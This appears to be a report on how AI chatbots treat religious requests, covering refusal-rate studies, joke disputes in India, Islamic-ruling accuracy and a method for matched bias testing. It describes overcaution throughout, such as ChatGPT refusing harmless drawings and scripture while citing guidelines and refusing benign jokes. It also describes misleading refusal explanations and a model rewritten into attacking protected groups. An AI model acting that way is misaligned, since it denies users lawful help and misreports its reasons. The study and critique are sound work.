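| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0% | 42% | 27% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0% | 32% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

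Only the two Chinese models refused to give arguments, and all their refusals concerned subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs.

Models had become more willing to write posts. On average, the eight models accepted about 77 percent of requests to write them, compared with 39 percent for the five chatbots in the 2024 study, although the prompts had also changed. Anthropic's overall acceptance rate rose from 36 to 73 percent and Google's from 46 to 91 percent.

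The study has limits. The researchers sent each prompt once, in English, in August and September 2025, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. None of their example topics is a dispute over religious doctrine. The test also measures only whether models refuse too much. Grok 4 refused nothing, but the prompts excluded illegal requests, so its perfect score doesn't show that it would refuse a request it should refuse.

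The test also does not explain why models were more reluctant to write posts. A request for a post, unlike a request for arguments, asks the model to take a side and implies that strangers will read the result. A prompt for a persuasive essay that only the user will read would help separate the effects of these two differences.

For most religious material, neither difference justifies a refusal. Religions and criticism of them both spread through advocacy. A woman who has left a strict church may want a post explaining why, and a mosque may want one inviting its neighbors to visit. A neutral list of arguments meets neither need, and offering only that puts people who write poorly at a disadvantage.

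A model is justified in explaining a view but declining to promote it when the view itself is an attack on people. If the view is that the doctrine of the Trinity makes no sense, the model should both list the arguments and write the post. If the view is that schools shouldn't hire Sikhs, the model should list the arguments people have made, because that can help someone answer them, but decline to write the post, because it would recruit supporters for discrimination.

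### Six requests and possible replies

The following replies are illustrations that nobody has tested on users. The first request comes from a student who asks why many Muslims reject images of Muhammad. The model should simply explain:

> Many Muslims worry that pictures of prophets could lead people to worship a person instead of God, and sayings attributed to Muhammad condemn people who make images of living things. The Quran doesn't explicitly forbid drawing Muhammad, and some Muslim artists have drawn him. Many Muslims also feel an insult to him as they would an insult to a parent.

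This reply attributes the belief to many Muslims, not all, and doesn't tell the student whether to agree with it. It contains no picture because the student didn't ask for one.

Another user wants a historical critique of the Gospel stories about Jesus's birth. The essay could begin:

> Matthew and Luke are hard to reconcile on the date of Jesus's birth. Matthew places it under King Herod, who probably died in 4 BCE. Luke connects it with a census under the governor Quirinius, which the historian Josephus dates about ten years later. Some Christian scholars propose an earlier census, but no clear record of one survives.

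The essay mentions the Christian scholars' answer because a good historian would. It doesn't need a warning that some readers may take offense. The same approach works for an essay on early Quran manuscripts.

The model should write the sketch for the user in Toronto. According to tradition, the Buddha left his wife and newborn son to search for enlightenment, which took him about six years. In the sketch, he could come home glowing and announce that he has found the end of suffering. His wife, holding a tired six-year-old, replies, "Wonderful. You can do bedtime."

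The joke is about the founder, and it uses a story that Buddhists themselves tell. If the model wrote about a clumsy tourist in a monastery instead, it would be refusing the request without admitting it. If she asks for a harsher sketch, the model can write one without attacking Buddhists. A developer has to test whether the model would write an equally sharp sketch about another religion's founder.

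Fourth, a user might ask for a persuasive case for atheism or for conversion. The case for atheism might open, "An earthquake buries a sleeping child. A loving God who could have stopped it would have." A church's leaflet might open, "You've spent years trying to prove that you deserve love. Come on Sunday and hear why you can stop." The user asked for one side, so the model should argue for it and perhaps offer to list the best objections afterward.

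Trying to convert people is part of religious freedom. In 1993 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Greece for convicting a Jehovah's Witness of proselytism, though it distinguished ordinary persuasion from putting improper pressure on people in distress. A model can follow the same distinction. It should decline to invent a miracle cure, or to write messages that exploit a particular widow's grief to get her to join.

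Filters can stop a chatbot from reciting scripture. In a video that spread in 2026, the voice version of ChatGPT read Genesis 1 and 3 but not Genesis 2, and said that its guidelines wouldn't let it talk about that. Some viewers concluded that OpenAI was censoring the Bible. Giatti (2026), in *No, ChatGPT isn't refusing to read Genesis 2 because of its content*, found that the chatbot wouldn't recite any Bible passage unless the user asked for the King James Version, which is old enough to be out of copyright. Copyright is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot read Genesis 1 and 3.

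A better reply would be, "I can't read this whole chapter aloud because the translation is under copyright. Here is the King James Version." The model should then start reading. It should also recite violent passages, such as the verse in Psalm 137 about dashing children against stones. A filter for violent language might block that verse, but a user who asks for a psalm isn't asking for help with an attack.

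The last request is for a post calling Hindus vermin. The model should decline:

> I won't write this, because calling Hindus vermin suggests that people should get rid of them. If your complaint is about noise from the temple, you could post this: "The loudspeakers on our street have kept my children awake until midnight three times this week. The temple and the council need to agree on a time to turn them off."

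The model should mention the temple only if the user complained about noise earlier. Otherwise it should ask what happened. It can still explain the insult to a historian. Broadcasters in Rwanda called Tutsi people cockroaches before and during the 1994 genocide, and students need to understand how that language worked.

### Pictures of sacred figures

Muslims disagree about pictures of Muhammad. Many Sunni scholars forbid them altogether, while many Shia Muslims are more accepting, and devotional portraits have been common in Iran. Artists in Tabriz painted his face in a world history in the early 1300s. In the 1590s, Ottoman artists illustrated a long account of his life, usually showing him with a veil over his face.

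An institution can do harm by ignoring these differences among Muslims. In 2022 an art-history instructor at Hamline University in Minnesota warned students and then showed them a medieval Persian painting of Muhammad. A Muslim student complained, the university decided not to bring the instructor back, and an administrator called the incident Islamophobic. The Muslim Public Affairs Council defended the instructor, and the university later retracted the term "Islamophobic". A model that refused to discuss or find the painting would repeat Hamline's mistake, because it would apply one Muslim view to everyone, including Muslims who disagree with it.

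New pictures of Muhammad are a harder question than old ones. Pictures are easy to share without their context, and people can understand them in any language, so developers have some reason to be more careful with pictures than with text. But a ban on every new picture of him would enforce a religious rule on people who don't accept it, and it would prevent respectful illustrations in history books as well as cartoons. A sensible default is to draw him only when a user clearly asks. A user who asks for a picture of Mecca in 630, for example, doesn't need the Prophet's face in it. Operators such as mosques can turn off pictures of him in their own services.

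Fudzilla's *ChatGPT hamstrung by hypersensitive terms and conditions* (2025) shows how a vague concern about offense can lead a model to refuse harmless requests. It reports that ChatGPT refused to draw Thoth, the ibis-headed god of ancient Egypt, because the picture might offend people who worship him today. ChatGPT then refused to draw an ordinary ibis, and it also refused to draw a snake and a wolf because those pictures might seem threatening. These are anecdotes about a model that is now old, and the article quotes no rule to support its claim that OpenAI's terms forbid pictures of Jesus and Muhammad. Still, a rule against drawing anything that somebody might worship would also prohibit pictures of cows, rivers and the sun.

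Realistic images of events that never happened need a stricter rule, because people may treat them as evidence. The dossier that Danish imams took to the Middle East included a news photograph of a man in a pig mask. He was a contestant in a French pig-squealing competition, but the dossier presented the picture as an insult to Muhammad. That deception relied on mislabeling a real photograph, but an image model can fabricate the whole scene.

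A model should decline to make a realistic photograph of a real person standing on a Quran, or of a crowd burning a real church that is still intact. The first could get that person killed, and the second could start reprisals against whoever gets the blame. A label saying that AI made the picture stops helping once someone crops it out. The model can instead offer a drawing, or a scene with an invented building and no recognizable people. That would satisfy most novelists and filmmakers but be much less useful to someone who wanted to frame a neighbor.

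### Wrong rulings

A model can also fail a religious user by answering with too much confidence. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) tested six models on Islamic rulings about topics such as prayer, fasting and divorce. They took the rulings from a Kuwaiti legal encyclopedia and prepared 120 questions, each in English and Arabic, with a separate answer for each of the four main Sunni schools of law, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs.

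The four Sunni schools of law sometimes contradict each other. For example, the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools approve of holding a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, but the Hanafi and Maliki schools don't. A model that gave one answer for all of "Islam" would be wrong for two of the four.

GPT-4o did best in English, with 46 percent of its answers fully correct, 38 percent partly correct and 17 percent wrong. In Arabic only 28 percent were fully correct, although the original rulings were in Arabic. Its English answers were better on the Hanafi school (56 percent) than on the Maliki school (37 percent), perhaps because more Hanafi material is online.

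The researchers then used a tenth of the questions to test whether the best three models would decline to answer when unsure. They told each model to say "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt, and even threatened it with jail. In English, GPT-4o never declined, and about 45 percent of its answers were wrong. In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90 percent of the time, answered 9 percent of the questions correctly and got 1 percent wrong. That is safer, but the model had given fully correct answers to 26 percent of the Arabic questions in the main test, so it probably declined to give some rulings that it could have given correctly.

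On the English questions, a stronger warning made GPT-4o express doubt more often but had the opposite effect on Fanar, a model built for Arabic and English. Fanar declined 25 percent of the questions after the first warning and only 4 percent after the stronger one, while its wrong answers rose from 48 to 54 percent. These results suggest that developers can't rely on a warning in the prompt to make a model cautious and have to test each language separately.

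The exact percentages are less reliable. GPT-4o helped write the questions and graded the answers, including its own, although human checkers mostly agreed with its grades. The graders could also mark an answer only partly correct for including extra information. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and newer models would probably answer more questions about Islamic law correctly.

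AI models can still make mistakes that matter. A woman who asks whether her husband's angry words have ended their marriage may act on the answer. The model should ask which school of religious law she follows, explain where the schools differ and say what it is unsure of. It should then suggest a qualified scholar for the ruling and a lawyer for civil law questions. If it said only that it can't discuss religion, she would learn nothing. If it guessed wrong, she might leave a valid marriage or stay in one that her school considers over.

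### Leaving religion out of everyday advice

Wingate and colleagues studied how often models leave religion out of their answers. They asked 27 models 150 questions that didn't mention religion, on subjects such as forgiveness, addiction and marriage. Another model then checked each answer for any reference to a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. On average, only about 8 percent of the answers contained one.

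For comparison, 1,125 Americans rated how strongly they would expect religion to come up in answers to such questions. Their average rating was close to "maybe". Religious people gave higher ratings, but even nonreligious people's were moderate.

The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers kept only the 150 of 343 questions with the biggest mismatch between people and models. They also asked people about a conversation between "two ordinary people" rather than one with a chatbot, and introduced the questions as "ethical, moral or religious", which may have made religion seem more relevant.

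Some of the scoring is also debatable. GPT-5.4 advised a user who regretted past mistakes to consider talking to a "spiritual advisor", but the researchers list that answer as having no religious content. They also fault an answer to "How old is the universe?" for giving the scientific age without mentioning creation stories. The short answer was the right one because the user asked for a number. The researchers also contradict themselves about grief, writing in one place that models mention religion relatively often when discussing it and in another that it is among the subjects where they mention religion least.

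The basic finding that models rarely bring up religion in personal advice still seems sound. Wingate and colleagues don't interpret this as hostility, and they can't say what causes it. Developers' efforts to avoid offense may have taught models to avoid the subject.

When someone is grieving, a model could mention clergy alongside therapists and friends, and offer more religious help if the user has said that she is Catholic. It doesn't need to put a prayer in every answer, and it should leave religion out if an atheist has asked for help without it.

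### How to word a refusal

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the refusals. In 77 percent of cases, the models didn't comply. Of those responses, 70 percent gave an ethical reason, calling the request harmful, illegal or wrong. Another 23 percent gave no reason, and only 6 percent cited rules or policies.

One sentence giving an ethical reason is enough when a model declines to write the post about vermin, but an ethical reason doesn't suit a lawful joke. If a court order prevents a model from showing a limerick to users in Turkey, telling them that "mocking religion is disrespectful" hides the real reason and blames them for the refusal.

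Sympathy can also be insulting. Li and colleagues found models responding to violent requests by suggesting mental-health support, which implies that the user is ill. A model shouldn't suggest counseling to someone just because she wants to make fun of her former church.

A model may be unable to identify the real reason for its refusal, as the inconsistent explanations in the Oversight Board's experiment suggest. The wording of a refusal should therefore depend on what stopped the answer. If a filter or a court order blocked it, the app should show its prepared notice. If the model refused because it classified the text as harmful, it should point to something in the request that the user can check, such as the word "vermin".

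When neither applies, the model can say, "I wasn't able to produce this, and I don't know why." This is better than inventing a guideline and gives the developer a more useful error report. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should already be explicit when it can't carry out an instruction, and in August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Whether to apologize matters less. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals in early 2024 and in 4 percent or fewer by early 2026. Li and colleagues regret the change, but they didn't test how users react to it. Earlier research they cite found that brief denials frustrate people more than replies that explain or redirect.

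Models offered to help with something else in 55 percent of their refusals and provided an alternative in 39 percent. Providing one is usually better than only offering, as long as the model first makes clear what it isn't doing and the alternative is close to what the user wanted. For example, someone who asked for a fake photograph of a priest burning a Quran may be able to use a drawing of an invented priest, but would have no use for a lecture on interfaith harmony.

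## Testing whether religions are treated alike

If a model writes a sketch about the Buddha but declines one about Moses, the difference may reflect a rule or chance. Users have complained about such differences since ChatGPT's first weeks, usually citing a few screenshots. Telling a real pattern from chance takes hundreds of matched requests and simple statistics.

### The joke disputes in India

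In early January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Twitter users noticed that it would tell a joke about the Hindu god Krishna but not about Jesus or Muhammad. Its refusals included the explanation that jokes about religious figures may offend people.

*Does ChatGPT Have Anti-Hindu Bias?* (Jagannathan, 2023) makes the most reasonable version of the complaint. Jagannathan, the editorial director of the Indian magazine *Swarajya*, conceded that the Krishna joke was not particularly offensive, but objected that ChatGPT seemed to protect only religions that believe in blasphemy. If so, ChatGPT gave a mild form of the heckler's veto to the religions whose followers most often demand protection.

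About two months after ChatGPT's launch, the Indian news outlet DNA published a angrier article, *Why Artificial Intelligence tech Chat GPT has been labeled as anti-Hindu*. It alleged "a big conspiracy" and claimed that Western scientists had designed the chatbot to humiliate Hinduism, but offered no evidence beyond the chatbot's answers. A complaint about a mild joke had become an accusation of a deliberate attack, much as in the campaigns that George describes, although neither article reports any violence.

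Religion Dispatches' *Via Jokes, ChatGPT Chooses Which Religious Traditions and Figures Deserve Respect* tested more figures after a Hindu reader wrote in. ChatGPT joked about Krishna, Vishnu, Shiva, the Buddha, Zeus and the African trickster god Anansi. It declined to joke about Jesus, Allah, Muhammad and Ramakrishna, a nineteenth-century Hindu mystic.

No simple rule fits these answers. A rule protecting real people but not gods would cover the Buddha and leave out Allah. A rule protecting Judaism, Christianity and Islam would leave out Ramakrishna. It would also have blocked the jokes ChatGPT made about baptism, bar mitzvahs and Fatima, whom it identified as Muslim. The best guess in the article was that ChatGPT treated Hindu gods as mythology. The tests support the complaint that Krishna got less protection than Jesus, but they don't suggest that anyone singled out Hinduism.

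Ynetnews' *ChatGPT avoids Muslim jokes, but antisemitic ones are fine* later reported that the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT refused jokes about Muslims but told jokes about Jews, including one about stingy Jewish mothers. The older GPT-3.5 version refused both.

In mid-2024 the hashtag #ShameOnMetaAI trended in India after people used Meta's assistant to write jokes about the Hindu gods Ram and Vishnu. Some users posted screenshots of it declining to joke about Muhammad, but others posted jokes about him that it had written. Pahwa (2024), in *About offensive AI outputs*, also got inconsistent results, though the assistant declined when asked for a disrespectful joke. Pahwa explains that a chatbot generates each answer afresh, can be influenced by earlier messages, and may confuse the god Ram with an ordinary man of that name. Two honest users could therefore easily post contradictory screenshots.

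A screenshot proves at most that a model gave a certain answer once. It doesn't show how many times the user tried or what came earlier in the chat, and people are more likely to share a surprising answer than a dull one.

Even a real gap in jokes wouldn't show that a model favors Muslims in general. Rebelo (2024), in *Meta AI’s Text-To-Image Feature Weaponised In India To Generate Harmful Imagery*, compared four image tools and found that Meta AI accepted even one-line toxic prompts and made the most photorealistic pictures. Deepfake Watch's *Meta AI Supercharges India’s Hate Factories* (2024) reported that people were using it to make dehumanizing images of Muslims. Meta AI thus sometimes declined to joke about Muhammad while helping people degrade his followers. If people deserve more protection than founders, it should have been stricter about the images than the jokes. In text, too,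 models often framed Islam negatively and Hinduism positively, according to earlier work cited in *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026).

### The humor study

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) tested jokes more systematically in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*. They wrote 80 requests with blanks for a speaker and a target. Half were explicitly benign, such as a request for a lighthearted TikTok joke about the target's funny habits, and half were malicious, such as a request for a joke attacking the target for being stupid.

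The researchers filled the blanks with 33 identities from ten categories. Five of the identities concerned religion: Jewish, Christian, Muslim, Hindu and atheist. They paired identities only within a category, so a request could have a Hindu joking about an atheist but not about a lawyer. They also sent versions of each request that named a target but no speaker.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4 answered each request once, giving 61,600 answers. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained the joke the user had asked for, ignoring any disclaimers. A gentler substitute counted as a refusal. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 97 percent of 1,540 sampled answers.

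The main measure was the change in refusal rate when the speaker and target swapped places. On average, the models other than Grok refused 73 percent of requests for a Christian's joke about a Muslim and 60 percent of requests for a Muslim's joke about a Christian. The largest gap involving religion was between atheists and Jews. Claude refused an atheist's jokes about Jews 31.3 percentage points more often than a Jew's jokes about atheists, and the gap was 25 points for DeepSeek. The differences for GPT-4o (15 points), Gemini (8.8) and Grok (3.8) could be due to chance.

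Religion produced smaller gaps than most other categories. The largest gap in the study was 67.5 points, between Claude's refusal rates for jokes by wealthy people about the poor and jokes by poor people about the wealthy.

Kim and colleagues conclude that models have learned a ranking of social privilege and refuse jokes that "punch down" at less powerful groups. The religious evidence for this is mixed. Claude was 15 percentage points more likely to refuse a joke about a Christian when the speaker was identified as either Muslim or Hindu than when no speaker was identified. It was also 12.5 points more likely to refuse a joke about a Hindu when the speaker was identified as Christian. Claude may instead be more likely to refuse any joke by a member of one religion about another. But the study includes 440 comparisons of this kind between different groups, and about 22 would look statistically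 significant by chance, so these effects are weak evidence for either explanation.

The models refused jokes much less often when the speaker belonged to the religion being joked about. Claude's refusal rate was 40 percentage points lower for a Hindu's jokes about Hindus than for the same jokes with no speaker named, and 36 points lower for a Muslim's jokes about Muslims.

In two further experiments, the researchers kept the jokes the same but changed who told them and who heard them. Models attributed malice more often to speakers from privileged groups and, when playing the listener, responded to those speakers more coldly. The detailed examples are mostly about disability, wealth, race and body size, so they add little about religion.

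The study's religious requests all target followers, so they don't show whether a model protects Muhammad more than Krishna. Its refusal rates also combine benign and malicious requests. Even if the models refused every malicious joke by a Christian about a Muslim, an overall rate of 73 percent means they also refused at least 46 percent of the benign ones. So much over-refusal (refusing a lawful request that carries no serious risk of harm) may matter more to users than the 13-point difference between the two directions.

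### Other comparisons between religions

When a model should refuse a request, a low refusal rate is the problem. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) adapted 800 harmful requests, such as for essays arguing that a group doesn't deserve education, to target ten religious groups. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B all refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Refusal rates were also low for Christians and atheists. The models gave Taoists, Christians and atheists less protection from real attacks.

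That weakness can hurt the better-protected groups too. The researchers took attacks that Llama had written on one group and asked it to rewrite them about a group it had refused to attack. For example, Llama turned a story blaming Taoists for global conflicts into one blaming Jews. Annotators judged about 90 percent of 500 such attempts successful.

Refusals meant to protect a religious group can also exclude its members. In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told models to answer as a member of a religion and say what emotion they would feel at an event such as a grandmother's death. Llama 2 13B refused 56 percent of the time when answering as a Jew and 32 percent as a Muslim, but only 6 percent as a Catholic. The task wasn't hateful, so the model had probably learned to treat the words "Jew" and "Muslim" as warning signs. GPT-4o, Mistral's model and the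 newer Llama 3 70B almost never refused.

Refusal rates can differ by religion and by model. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested how models that can read images assign values to different settings. On questions about political values, InternVL3-8B refused 72 percent of the time when the setting was a Christian church, 59 percent when it was a mosque and 52 percent when it was a Hindu temple. Qwen2.5-VL refused none of the questions.

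Newer chatbots may treat religions differently without refusing anything. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They told each model that the user had belonged to one religion for life and felt drawn to another, and asked for its thoughts. They did this in both directions for every pair of 14 religious and nonreligious groups. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

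Every model encouraged some changes of faith more than the reverse. On average, the models encouraged joining Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs more than leaving them, and encouraged leaving atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses more than joining them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, warned a Jewish user about the Witnesses' failed prophecies and the consequences of leaving.

Israelsen and colleagues don't call all of this bias, because some religions demand more of their members or don't seek converts. A warning that former members often lose contact with their families can be useful if it is accurate. But a model should give a similar warning about any group with a similar record, and testers can't check this by counting only refusals.

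### How to run a matched test

A developer, an operator or an outside researcher can run the following test, which draws on all these studies and is meant to avoid their weaknesses.

1. **Decide which answers are right.** Keep lawful satire, which the model should write, separate from attacks on people, which it should refuse. A gap in the first kind means unequal help, and a gap in the second means unequal protection.
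2. **Write prompts that differ only in the religion.** This is easy for followers ("a lighthearted joke about a Sikh's cooking") but harder for founders, because Hinduism has no single founder and Krishna is a god while Muhammad is a prophet. Use several revered figures from each religion, and ask believers whether the figures are of similar importance.
3. **Test doctrines, founders and followers separately.** The ChatGPT dispute in India was about revered figures, while the humor study was about followers, so neither result can confirm or refute the other.
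4. **Send each prompt several times, in a new chat each time.** This shows whether a model refuses consistently or, like Meta AI in 2024, changes its answer from one try to the next.
5. **Repeat the test in other languages.** Native speakers should check that a mild joke in English hasn't become a slur in Hindi or Arabic.
6. **Have people check the refusal labels for each religion.** A classifier can be accurate overall, as the Oversight Board's was, and still make most of its mistakes on one religion.
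7. **Score the completed answers for harshness.** Reviewers can rate each joke from 1 to 7, ideally with the religion's name hidden.

The label check matters because automatic labels can be crude. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted any answer that began with "I don't" as a refusal, which would include "I don't feel angry, only sad." In Khorramrouz and Levy's study, the automatic labels were reliable for full refusals but often wrong about whether an answer had a disclaimer.

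If a model refuses the cruelest requests about one religion, the harshness score for its remaining jokes about that religion will be misleadingly low. Reviewers should therefore compare only prompts that the model answered for both religions. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 12 religions in India, used a second model to compare two such answers directly. The tested models gave some groups more detailed and sympathetic advice than others.

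The tester should also record the date, the model version, the operator's instructions and any filters. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether a change in responses came from the model or its settings.

### Calculating the gap

In a hypothetical test, a developer sends a model 300 satire requests about religion A and the same 300 about religion B, changing only the religion named. The model refuses 36 requests about A (12 percent) and 63 about B (21 percent). The difference between these rates, called the refusal gap, is 9 percentage points.

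Another 300 requests would give a slightly different gap. The standard error estimates how much the gap would vary:

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 300 + 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.03, or 3 points

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95 percent interval of 3 to 15 points. If the developer ran the whole test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true gap. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true gap could be small or large. With only 100 requests per religion and the same refusal rates, the interval would run from −1 to 19. Narrowing it to 2 points on either side of the estimate would take about 2,600 requests per religion.

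The formula assumes that all 600 answers are unrelated, which isn't true in a matched test. Suppose the developer wrote 300 templates and used each once for A and once for B. Some templates are so harsh that the model refuses them for both religions, and these tell us nothing about the gap. A paired analysis uses the templates on which the two answers differ. Say the model refused 30 templates for both religions, 6 only for A and 33 only for B. The gap is still 9 points, because (33 − 6) ÷ 300 = 0.09, but the standard error is now smaller:

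√(33 + 6 − (33 − 6)² ÷ 300) ÷ 300 ≈ 0.02, or 2 points

The interval narrows to between 5 and 13 points.

Repeating prompts has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer wrote only 60 templates and sent each one five times per religion. Answers to the same request tend to be alike, so five of them provide less information than answers to five different requests. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The 300 requests then provide only as much information as 100 different ones, and the simple interval is again −1 to 19. A developer who ignored this could report a gap that doesn't exist.

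A clustered analysis deals with both problems. The developer calculates the gap for each of the 60 templates, averages the gaps, and estimates the uncertainty in that average from how much the gaps vary.

An overall gap can also hide where the problem is. The same 99 refusals might break down like this:

| Target of the request | Refused for A | Refused for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrines | 4 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1 point |
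| Founders | 8 of 100 | 34 of 100 | 26 points |
| Followers | 24 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 0 points |
| All requests | 36 of 300 | 63 of 300 | 9 points |

The developer needs to find out why the model protects B's founder. It should also ask why the model refuses nearly a quarter of lawful jokes about followers of either religion, a problem the gap doesn't reveal.

The more religions a test includes, the more false alarms it will produce. Ten religions make 45 pairs, and about two of them would show a statistically significant gap by chance even if the model treated every religion the same. The developer should choose the most important comparisons beforehand and check any surprising gap with new prompts.

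### Whether refusal rates should be equal

The best argument for equal refusal rates is that a developer can't easily defend unequal ones to the people they disadvantage. A Hindu who sees a model joke about Krishna but decline to joke about Jesus will reasonably ask why it treats the two religions differently. But religions differ in ways that might justify unequal treatment.

One difference between cases is the risk of violence. Refusing more jokes about one religion because its extremists have killed people would give in to a heckler's veto. But refusing because of a credible threat to identifiable people can be fair if the same rule applies whichever religion the attackers claim to defend. A model that follows this rule may refuse more requests about one religion while more people are making threats in its name, without favoring that religion.

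Minority status is a better reason for unequal treatment, at least for jokes about a religion's followers. A joke that portrays a small, distrusted group as criminals can make its members' lives harder in a way that the same joke about a secure majority doesn't. Kim and colleagues think a fair model can treat groups differently depending on context, but they still want it to refuse a malicious joke whichever group it targets.

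But which religions are minorities depends on the country. Muslims are a minority in India and a majority in Pakistan, while the reverse is true of Hindus. A model that always protects Muslims more than Hindus is applying a fixed ranking, even if that ranking fits the United States. A tester can check for this by changing the country along with the religion. If the model takes extra care with jokes about Muslims for an Indian audience, it should take the same care with jokes about Hindus for a Pakistani one.

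Religions also differ in their beliefs about images. Many Hindus keep pictures of Krishna at home and pray before them, so a model that adds his face to a festival poster without being asked will probably please the user. Adding Muhammad's face unasked could cause serious offense for no benefit. It therefore makes little sense to expect a model to draw both figures at equal rates when nobody requested them, but equal rates do make sense when a user clearly asks for a drawing of either one.

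Nobody can reliably measure how hurt believers feel across religions, so a developer that tried to equalize that hurt, as some people would rather do, would end up giving the most protection to whichever group complained loudest. Jagannathan's objection applies here too, since a religion whose followers usually shrug off jokes would get less protection because of their tolerance.

Equal refusal rates can also hide unfair treatment. A model might refuse 10 percent of requests about each of two religions, but refuse requests for hateful posts about one and homework questions about the other. A better goal is to apply the same rules to every religion, with wrongful refusals and wrongful answers equally rare for each. An unexplained gap in refusal rates is a reason to investigate. The developer should be able to name the rule that caused the gap and show that it still applies when the religions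 trade places, which a rule like "Islam is sensitive" would not.

### Why refusing everyone is a poor remedy

The quickest way to close a gap in refusal rates is to refuse more requests. In the invented example, the developer could raise A's refusal rate to 21 percent, which would deny jokes to 27 more users without helping anyone who asked about B. Refusing all 600 requests would also close the gap, but it would add 501 refusals. GPT-3.5 treated the two groups equally in this way when it declined jokes about both Jews and Muslims.

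A blanket refusal to joke about religion would also deny help to believers, who often joke about their own religions. A rabbi who wants a funny opening for a sermon would get no more help than someone who wants an insult. Wingate and colleagues argue similarly that leaving religion out of everyday advice "gently erases it" from public discussion, and that secularism isn't necessarily neutral. A model that jokes about politics, sport and marriage but never about religion isn't neutral either, because it treats religion as something people shouldn't laugh at.

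A ban on religious jokes would not treat all religions alike either, because the model would still have to decide what counts as a religion. ChatGPT's early answers about Krishna and Zeus show how badly a model can make that decision. Some people worship the Greek gods today, so leaving those gods out of the ban would favor large religions over small ones, but including them would rule out a lot of harmless comedy about Zeus.

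However, if a model refuses to attack followers of some religions but not others, the developer should make it refuse for all of them. For example, a model that declines to write that Jews cause the world's wars but agrees to write the same about Taoists should be made to decline both.

For lawful satire, the developer should lower the higher refusal rate. It can start with the 33 templates that the model refused only for B, look for what they have in common, and fix the filter or the training that caused the refusals. It should then test the model again with new templates, in case the model has learned only to pass the old ones, and confirm that the model still refuses attacks on B's followers.
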